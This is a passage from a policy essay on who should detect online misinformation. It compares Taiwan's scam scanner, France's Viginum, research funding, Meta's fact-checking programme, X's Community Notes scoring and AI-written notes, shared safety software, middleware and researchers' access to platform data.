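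By 13 July 2026 the public had sent in 1,105,170 reports, and agencies had confirmed 542,082 of them (49%) as fraud, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026). A platform that removed everything people reported would therefore probably take down many honest advertisements. The ministry says the platforms also turn the patterns that officials report into training examples and detection rules. Reporting these patterns is a useful job for a government, because detecting new kinds of scam requires newly labelled examples.

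The ministry reports that the investment scams its scanner detected fell from a peak of 77,484 a week in 2024 to about 388 a week in June 2026, and impersonations from 38,139 to about 670. Comparing the worst week with a recent average exaggerates the fall, and the count drops when scammers learn to evade the scanner. The drop also coincided with Taiwan's rule that platforms must verify advertisers.

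Scammers haven't given up. Meta says it removed over 3.1 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between January and mid-July 2026, according to the blog KOCPC (2026). That is about 110,000 a week, roughly 100 times as many as the ministry's scanner now finds. If both figures are right, Meta may be catching most scams before the ministry sees them, possibly because the law gives it a reason to.

Police figures that Meta cites show that fraud losses in Taiwan were 71% lower in July 2026 than in August 2024, but the figures cover many kinds of fraud and compare only two months. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department centre, says that losses halved in the first year, saving almost $700 million a month. That amount is hard to believe, because even opposition politicians who complained about the losses put them at NT$164.3 billion over two years, or only about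 $220 million a month.

The scanner also depends on enforcement. In 2025 Taiwan's criminal investigators complained that the ministry hadn't penalised Meta. They said the company removed scams only when told to, and described an "endless loop" of monitoring and reporting (Taiwan News). That August the ministry fined Meta NT$2.5 million, or about $82,000, for responding too slowly. Taipei's city government had notified the company of 1,763 infractions, of which 77 concerned a failure to remove false advertisements, the Taipei Times reports. Meta can challenge such fines through the ordinary administrative courts. It is less clear what an honest advertiser can do if a platform removes its advertisement by mistake, and the ministry's announcements don't include the number of such removals.

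### France's search for foreign interference

Viginum, which France created in 2021 and attached to the prime minister's office, looks for foreign operations in online debate. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2026), a transcript of a May hearing, lists four criteria: an operation must involve a foreign actor, use plainly inaccurate or misleading content, spread it artificially and on a large scale, and threaten the nation's fundamental interests. Viginum collects only public material. Until February 2026 it could do so only on platforms with more than five million monthly visitors, but a new decree removed that limit, according to *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026).

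Officials say that Viginum doesn't decide what is true. One of the four criteria requires some judgement about content, but the service mostly investigates who runs a network of accounts and how it spreads material. Its head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, told deputies in April that about 80% of operations exploit true information and 20% invent something. Viginum is therefore poorly suited to detecting misinformation in general. The tea seller is outside its remit if he is French and posts from his own account, even if his video is false.

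Viginum can't order anyone to remove anything. Its deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, explains in an interview with Pédech (2026), in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*, that it reports fake accounts to the platforms, which check them against their own rules and decide what to do. EU law requires the platforms to hear appeals from users who lose an account. An independent ethics committee supervises Viginum and publishes its own report every year.

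Beaune and Loiseau (2026) report in *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen !* that Viginum has documented 259 manipulations since its creation, 174 of them linked to foreign interference. Four operations targeted the local elections of March 2026. Dhiver says few people saw them, partly because Viginum alerted the platforms and exposed the operations publicly. This is the agency's assessment of its own work, and the operations might have failed anyway.

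Exposure doesn't seem to deter the most persistent operators. Viginum had attributed 77 operations to the pro-Russian group Storm-1516 by May 2025, and more than 160 by April 2026. It can link a new operation to a known group within six hours, but identifying an unfamiliar group can take two and a half months, by which time an election may be over. Some foreign falsehoods have no government behind them. In December 2025, an AI-generated video of an invented coup in France got more than 17 million views on Facebook and TikTok. A young man from Burkina Faso had made it to advertise his video-making services.

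One of the four election operations tested Viginum's independence because it targeted La France Insoumise, a left-wing opposition party. In May, François Piquemal, one of the candidates the operation had attacked, cited a newspaper report that the government had censored and shelved Viginum's findings. The interior minister denied hiding anything and promised to publish them (Assemblée nationale's *Ingérences étrangères lors des élections municipales*). The full account appeared in June, almost three months after the election. Viginum had traced the operation to Israel and noted similarities with the work of an Israeli company, but couldn't establish who had paid for it. Nicolas Roche, the official who oversees Viginum, told deputies that France still had to decide how independent its system for protecting elections should be in 2027.

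Beaune, a senior French official, and Loiseau, a member of the European Parliament, recommend Canada's system, in which a panel can warn voters about a serious threat to an election. They call the panel independent, though its members are senior civil servants. They also say that Canada, by exposing foreign operations, kept them from significantly affecting its elections of 2019, 2021 and 2025. But the panel issued no warning in 2019 or 2021, so its warnings can't have limited the effect of foreign operations in those years.

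### Paying for research

A government that only funds research is less involved in judging individual posts than one that runs detection itself. The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, has paid for projects such as vera.ai, which developed tools that help journalists check images, videos and claims. The European Commission chooses the subjects it will fund, and outside experts score the applications. The researchers decide which posts to study, but they can't remove any. Nobody seems to have measured how much such tools reduce the misinformation people see.

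In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded similar work. Its grants included about $5 million each for several teams building tools against misinformation. In 2024 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused the NSF of paying for automated censorship. The researchers replied that their tools didn't remove posts. The concern still has some basis, because a platform could use a publicly funded tool to remove them.

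In April 2025 the NSF said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to restrict Americans' protected speech. It cancelled hundreds of grants on misinformation and other subjects, such as diversity, and told recipients they couldn't appeal to the agency. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation the same month. In June a federal judge ordered agencies to restore many grants to University of California researchers, but no federal programme on a similar scale seems to have replaced the cancelled misinformation research. The EU announced €500 million in May to attract scientists from abroad, but that money is for every field.

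The cuts also make it harder to test the critics' complaint that detectors wrongly flag conservative posts more often than liberal ones. Testing it takes the same kind of research, which platforms have little reason to publish themselves. Longer grants that politicians can't easily cancel would help, though a new government could still refuse to renew them.

### What a state can do without judging political truth

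A government can most safely detect misinformation when its supporters and opponents would accept the same evidence. For example, a public register shows whether an investment firm has a licence, and technical traces can show that one operator runs a hundred accounts. A government can look for unlicensed firms and fake accounts and report them to platforms. It can also publish its own records, supply labelled examples of fraud and pay independent researchers to test detectors. It should not rule on claims about its own conduct, even if people can appeal, because the threat of an order can silence people who would have won their appeals.

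Choosing what to look for is still political. An agency could report hostile countries' networks promptly and friendly countries' networks late, and every finding would be correct. Someone outside the government therefore needs to see the cases the agency didn't pursue as well as those it did.

Health claims are harder to classify. Medicines regulators already decide whether a seller may advertise a product as a cancer treatment, so they can act against a man who sells tea as one without judging anyone's politics. A woman who believes him and shares his video isn't selling anything, and the regulator may have made mistakes that other patients want to criticise. It can publish the evidence on the tea and let someone else decide what to do about her post.

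## Third parties: fact-checkers, volunteers and independent services

Professional fact-checkers and volunteers already judge many posts like the tea video. They have no advertising revenue to protect and, unlike a minister, no department to defend. But somebody has to pay them or persuade them to work for nothing, and whoever does so may gain some control over them:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who judges posts | Who can end it |
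|---|---|---|---|
| A platform hires fact-checkers | The platform | Fact-checkers | The platform |
| Volunteers write and rate corrections | Mostly the volunteers, with their time | Volunteers, through the platform's formula | The platform |
| A fund supports fact-checkers or researchers | Companies, foundations or governments | Whoever receives the grant | The donors |
| Platforms share free software | Companies and foundations | Each platform | The donors, though the published code remains |
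| Users choose a labelling service | Users, donors or the service's owner | The service | The service, or a platform that cuts off its data |

Besides independence, a third party needs the platform's data to find false posts, and it has to check them before most people have seen them.

### Meta's fact-checking programme

Mark Zuckerberg announced Facebook's fact-checking programme in 2016, after critics accused the company of spreading misinformation around that year's American election (Lacourt, *Meta terminates its fact-checking programme*, 2025). By January 2025 Meta had contracts with ten fact-checking organisations in the United States and similar arrangements in about 119 countries, according to Poynter (2025). Poynter is the journalism institute behind PolitiFact, one of the programme's first partners.

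Meta's software suggested posts to check, and fact-checkers could also find their own. If they rated a post false, Meta added a warning label with a link to the fact-check and showed the post to fewer people. Its software then looked for copies, so one fact-check could affect thousands of posts. Meta said that Europeans saw 68 million items with fact-checking labels on Facebook and Instagram in the second half of 2023. PolitiFact's *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership* explains that people could appeal against a rating or correct their post.

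Fact-checkers judged the claims, but Meta decided what they could rate and what happened after a rating. For example, it exempted politicians' own posts from fact-checking. Meta also set the budget, and said in 2022 that it had spent more than $100 million since 2016 on programmes supporting fact-checking, an amount it now earns from advertising in about three and a half hours.

Meta has never disclosed exactly how much a false rating reduces a post's reach. In 2017 BuzzFeed News published an email in which a Facebook manager said that a false rating cut a story's future impressions by 80%, but that this typically took more than three days. By then, many stories would already have reached most of their audience.

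Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* describes newer evidence from a team led by researchers at Sciences Po, a French university. One of them worked as a fact-checker at the news agency AFP for 18 months from December 2021 and collected data on 944 dubious stories. The team compared the stories AFP checked with similar ones it left alone, and found that fact-checking reduced the reach of false stories. Part of the reduction may have come from users' own reactions rather than from Facebook demoting the stories. However, AFP left some stories alone because it couldn't find definitive evidence, and such stories might spread differently anyway.

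### Why Meta ended the programme in the United States

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace American fact-checkers with a version of Community Notes, X's system of volunteer corrections. He said fact-checkers were too "politically biased" and had contributed to "censorship" (Michigan Public, 2025). Fact-checkers replied that they only added information, and that Meta decided how to moderate posts.

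Demotion can greatly reduce a post's audience, so concern about its effect on speech was reasonable, but Meta could have kept the fact-checks and stopped demoting posts. Zuckerberg offered no evidence that the fact-checkers were biased, although many Americans suspected it. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers would favour one side. That survey measured distrust, which even accurate fact-checkers could provoke among people whose side they correct more often.

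*The Art of the (Platform) Deal* argues that Meta was using its moderation policies to win favour with right-wing politicians. Meta announced the end of the programme 13 days before President Trump's inauguration, which fits that argument, but ending it also saved money.

Outside the United States, the programme continues for now. Indicator reported in January 2026 that Meta had renewed many contracts until the end of the year, often for much less money. In September, Meta said it would test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries and suggested that its work with fact-checkers could end (Bell, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, 2026). The Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust to review its content decisions, asked the company not to replace fact-checking with notes (Geo News, *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking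 with Community Notes*, 2026), but Meta doesn't have to follow such advice.

Meta says its American users now add notes to twice as many posts a day as the fact-checking programme labelled, but they aren't the same posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025, and found notes on only 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Mantzarlis helped to set up Meta's fact-checking programme, so he isn't a neutral judge of its replacement, but Meta didn't dispute his figures in its reply. It said its notes were newer than X's and needed time. Meta has said that a note won't reduce a post's distribution, so notes should reduce engagement less than false ratings did.

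### How much fact-checkers depend on platforms

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. Among the 85 participants in Meta's programme that gave figures, 37.7% got more than half of their 2025 revenue from Meta, and 21.2% got more than three-quarters. An organisation in that position may hesitate to embarrass Meta even if nobody at the company threatens it.

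On average, Meta supplied 34.3% of revenue, down from 45.5% in 2024, while grants supplied 46.2%. The averages for all sources add up to about 128%, so they can't be shares of the whole industry's income. Each average probably leaves out organisations that received nothing from that source.

About 76% of the fact-checking organisations called their finances vulnerable or in crisis, and 38.3% had cut staff. The share covering climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%, and the share covering public health fell from 95.6% to 86.1%. Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) found that most have survived so far, but a drop in funding can leave false claims unchecked long before an organisation closes.

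Replacing Meta's money with public money would make fact-checkers dependent on governments instead. Nearly three in ten of the organisations reported pressure, restrictions or interference from governments. The end of American foreign aid through USAID had also already reduced funding for media in many countries.

### How Community Notes selects a correction

Anyone who joins Community Notes on X can propose a note on a post, and other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A simple majority vote would let the larger political side win, so X looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Wojcik and colleagues describe the original scoring model, which predicts each rating on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

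predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software infers each rater's viewpoint from earlier ratings, without data on how anyone votes. When a rater and a note lean the same way, the last term is positive and accounts for some of the rater's approval. The note's score measures the approval that isn't due to shared views. In the original version, X showed notes that scored at least 0.40.

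Sometimes either a note's slant or its score could explain the ratings. The model then relies mostly on slant, because it penalises high scores five times as heavily. Suppose the overall average is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and half have a viewpoint of −1 and half of +1. With many ratings, three invented notes would score as follows:

| | Helpful, raters at −1 | Helpful, raters at +1 | Note's score | Does X show it? |
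|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one side rates it | No ratings | 90% | 0.12 | No |
| The sides disagree | 10% | 90% | 0.30 | No |
| Both sides like it | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | Yes |

The note that only one side rated has 90% approval, which is 0.7 above the average of 0.2, so its score and slant must add up to 0.7. The total penalty is smallest when the slant is 0.58 and the score is 0.12. An earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, would have shown this note and rejected the one that both sides liked.

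However, a false note can pass if both sides share the mistaken belief it repeats, and an accurate note about a stolen-election claim can fail because one side rejects it. The method should suit the tea video better, since Americans don't divide by party over whether tea cures cancer. The notes that X does show seem to be accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97% were entirely correct. Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X.

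### Most notes never appear, and the rest arrive late

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study from the free-market think tank R Street, examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Only about 10% reached the status that makes them visible to everyone. Most of the others remained undecided, either because too few people rated them or because their support came mainly from one political side. Similarly, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of health notes never got past the "needs more ratings" stage.

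Once a note appears, it greatly reduces a post's spread. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note, and another that put the reduction in spread at 62%. But *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, whereas the average post gets half of its reposts within 6.25 hours.

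If reposting kept halving at that rate, only about 13% of a post's reposts would come after 18.1 hours. A note that prevented 46% of those would reduce total reposts by about 6%. This estimate is rough, and the reduction would be larger for a post that keeps spreading for days. Still, a faster note could help more than a more persuasive one.

Some notes also disappear after X displays them. Showing a note to everyone attracts new ratings, which can push its score back below the threshold. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that the number of ratings rose by 89.5% when X displayed notes that later disappeared, compared with 17.3% for notes that stayed. It is sensible to remove a note that only looked popular at first, but people could use the same process to remove an accurate note they dislike.

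### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes. Human volunteers still rate the notes, and the same formula decides which ones appear. X also runs its own program, the largest, using its company's Grok models. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 this program wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while its notes received only 22% of volunteers' ratings. The number of notes shown each day had risen by 86% in about a year. No human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts with a visible note, although humans may have seen the AI note and decided that the post didn't need another.

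Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the visible Community Notes on X in the first three weeks of May, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Some of the eight may belong to X, which runs its program through several accounts.

Raters seem to like AI notes. R Street found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. In a more careful test, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own program for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes. But X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so humans usually wrote first and collected more ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher, though their advantage was much smaller among right-leaning raters than among others.

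AI writers are less good at recognising when a post doesn't need correcting. In half of the "not helpful" ratings in R Street's data, raters said the note was unnecessary, often because the post was a joke.

X trains its note-writing program on what volunteers have found helpful. The program also withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers time, but it could lead the program to avoid accurate corrections that one side dislikes.

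X has also tried letting volunteers suggest improvements to notes drafted by AI. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the suggestions made notes more helpful, but that X showed these notes less often than ones written by a human or an AI alone. A major reason was that too few people rated them. AI can write almost unlimited notes, but there are now too few people to judge them.

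### The cost to volunteers

X doesn't pay the volunteers who rate notes, which makes Community Notes look cheap. Volunteers made about 33.6 million ratings in the seven months R Street studied. If each rating took 1.5 minutes and an hour of a volunteer's time is worth $15, as R Street assumes, they worked 840,000 hours, as much as about 720 full-time employees, and gave X $12.6 million worth of labour. That doesn't include the time people spent writing notes.

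Because most notes are never shown, volunteers made 908 ratings for every human note that X showed, and 304 for every AI note. Their time was worth about $340 per human note shown and $114 per AI note. For $340, a professional on $30 an hour could spend 11 hours researching a claim. Volunteers' ratings do provide evidence that people with different politics accept the correction, which a professional can't provide. But replacing paid fact-checkers with volunteers may shift the cost of checking to a platform's users without reducing it.

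Volunteers can also leave. Indicator's *Community Notes big in Japan* reports that the number of people writing notes each month had fallen by 8.4%, although it grew among Japanese speakers. X controls the formula and could close the system at any time. But it publishes the code and the ratings, which outsiders used for most of the research above, and says its staff can't edit notes.

### Funds with several donors or an independent manager

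A company's money can support research that reflects badly on it. Google, which owns YouTube, promised the European Media and Information Fund €25 million over five years when the fund began in 2021. The fund, which is managed by a Portuguese charity called the Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation, paid for Science Feedback's European study. The study reported that misinformation on YouTube had increased and that most of the eligible unreliable channels seemed to be earning money.

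Having a manager between the donor and the researchers makes it harder for the donor to punish them for one unfavourable result. But Google could still decline to renew its support for the fund. Researchers can also have their own interests. Fact-checking organisations judged the posts in that study, and they may attract more funding if misinformation appears to be common. Publishing the method and the sample lets others check whether such interests biased the findings.

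The EU also spends public money on the European Digital Media Observatory, which connects fact-checkers and researchers across the member states. In 2025 the European Commission offered €5 million for a network of fact-checkers with a shared collection of their work. Sharing saves money because one organisation's research on the tea can help others deal with the same claim in their own languages. But the Commission isn't neutral about claims concerning the EU, so fact-checkers who depend on its money need the same protection from their donor as those who depend on Google's.

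Neither kind of fund can make a platform act. Under Meta's programme, rating a post false led directly to a label and fewer views. A fact-checker with a grant can publish an article about the tea video, but the video may keep spreading unless the platform chooses to act on the article.

### Shared safety software

Small platforms often can't afford the systems that large ones build. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that began in February 2025, develops free software for them. Its founding partners include Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, and it raised $27 million from companies and foundations for its first four years.

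Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 small platforms each need a system for reviewing flagged posts, and building one costs $2 million. Building separate systems would cost $100 million in total. Sharing one system, with each platform spending $100,000 to adapt it, would cost $7 million. But each platform would prefer that the others pay the $2 million, so such projects tend to need donors.

ROOST's early work has concentrated on child safety. Its tools can sort posts, apply a platform's rules and send difficult cases to reviewers, which could also help a platform act on misinformation. But the tools don't establish whether a claim is true, such as a video's claim that a tea cures cancer, and a platform that earns money from the video can set a threshold that never flags it. Shared software therefore helps platforms that want to detect misinformation but can't afford to, and does little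 about platforms that don't want to detect it.

### Labels and filters that users choose

In 2020 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed "middleware", independent services that would filter or label what people see on a large platform. A cancer charity, for example, might mark posts that make false claims about treatment. The platform would send the charity the posts in a user's feed, then hide the marked ones or show a warning, depending on the user's settings. Another user could choose a religious group's filter or none at all, so no company or government would decide what everyone sees.

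On Bluesky, anyone can run a labelling service that reads public posts and attaches labels to them. Users choose which services to subscribe to and what the app should do with each service's labels. Arora and colleagues built one called CrossNote, which takes notes from X and attaches them to Bluesky posts that make the same claim.

The researchers took 340 claims that had received notes on X in one week of May 2026, leaving out those that depended on an image or video. They searched 12.8 million Bluesky posts from a two-week period and found 916 matches between a claim and a post, covering at least 140 of the claims. In 48% of these matches, the note already existed when the Bluesky post appeared, so the post could have been labelled almost immediately. Reusing notes could therefore avoid much of the delay seen on X.

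CrossNote's software wasn't reliable enough to run unsupervised. It found about 70% of the known matches, and about 27% of the notes it chose didn't apply to the post. CrossNote also depends on X's unpaid volunteers, and on X continuing to publish their work.

CrossNote is a prototype that its makers run only occasionally, so it doesn't show who would pay for a permanent service. If a service cost $2 million a year and 1% of a platform's 10 million users subscribed, each subscriber would have to pay $20 a year. Few people may want to pay that much to learn that they are wrong. Donors could cover the cost instead, or a law could make platforms share some of their advertising revenue with the services. But a service paid per subscriber might avoid labelling claims its subscribers like to believe.

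A larger problem is that the people who most need a label may not choose to see it. The woman who trusts the tea seller is unlikely to subscribe to the cancer charity's service, and she might prefer one the seller recommends. Middleware gives users more control over their feeds, but it can't by itself prevent harm to the people those users persuade.

### Access to platforms' data

A labelling service on Bluesky doesn't need permission to see public posts, because Bluesky publishes them in a live stream. Most large platforms make this much harder. Science Feedback and its partners asked six platforms twice for a random sample, and cited a provision of the Digital Services Act that gives researchers access to public data, but only LinkedIn provided one. LinkedIn also turned out to have the least misinformation, so sharing the data may have been less risky for it than for the others.

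For the other platforms, the researchers had to rely on search tools and interfaces that those companies control. If a platform's search function leaves out some false posts, a study that relies on it will tend to underestimate misinformation. No platform shared its payment records, so outsiders can't tell how much money false posts earn.

Platforms have some good reasons to be cautious about sharing data with outsiders. In 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. The case strongly supports protecting private messages and lists of friends, but it gives platforms little reason to withhold a sample of posts that anyone can already read.

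Researchers can get around some restrictions with browser extensions, as the researchers who hid toxic posts did. But an extension covers only people who agree to install it, and it generally can't access posts in the phone apps where people do much of their scrolling. Bluesky's open stream avoids both limits for public posts, though it also lets advertisers, governments and stalkers collect everything a person has posted.
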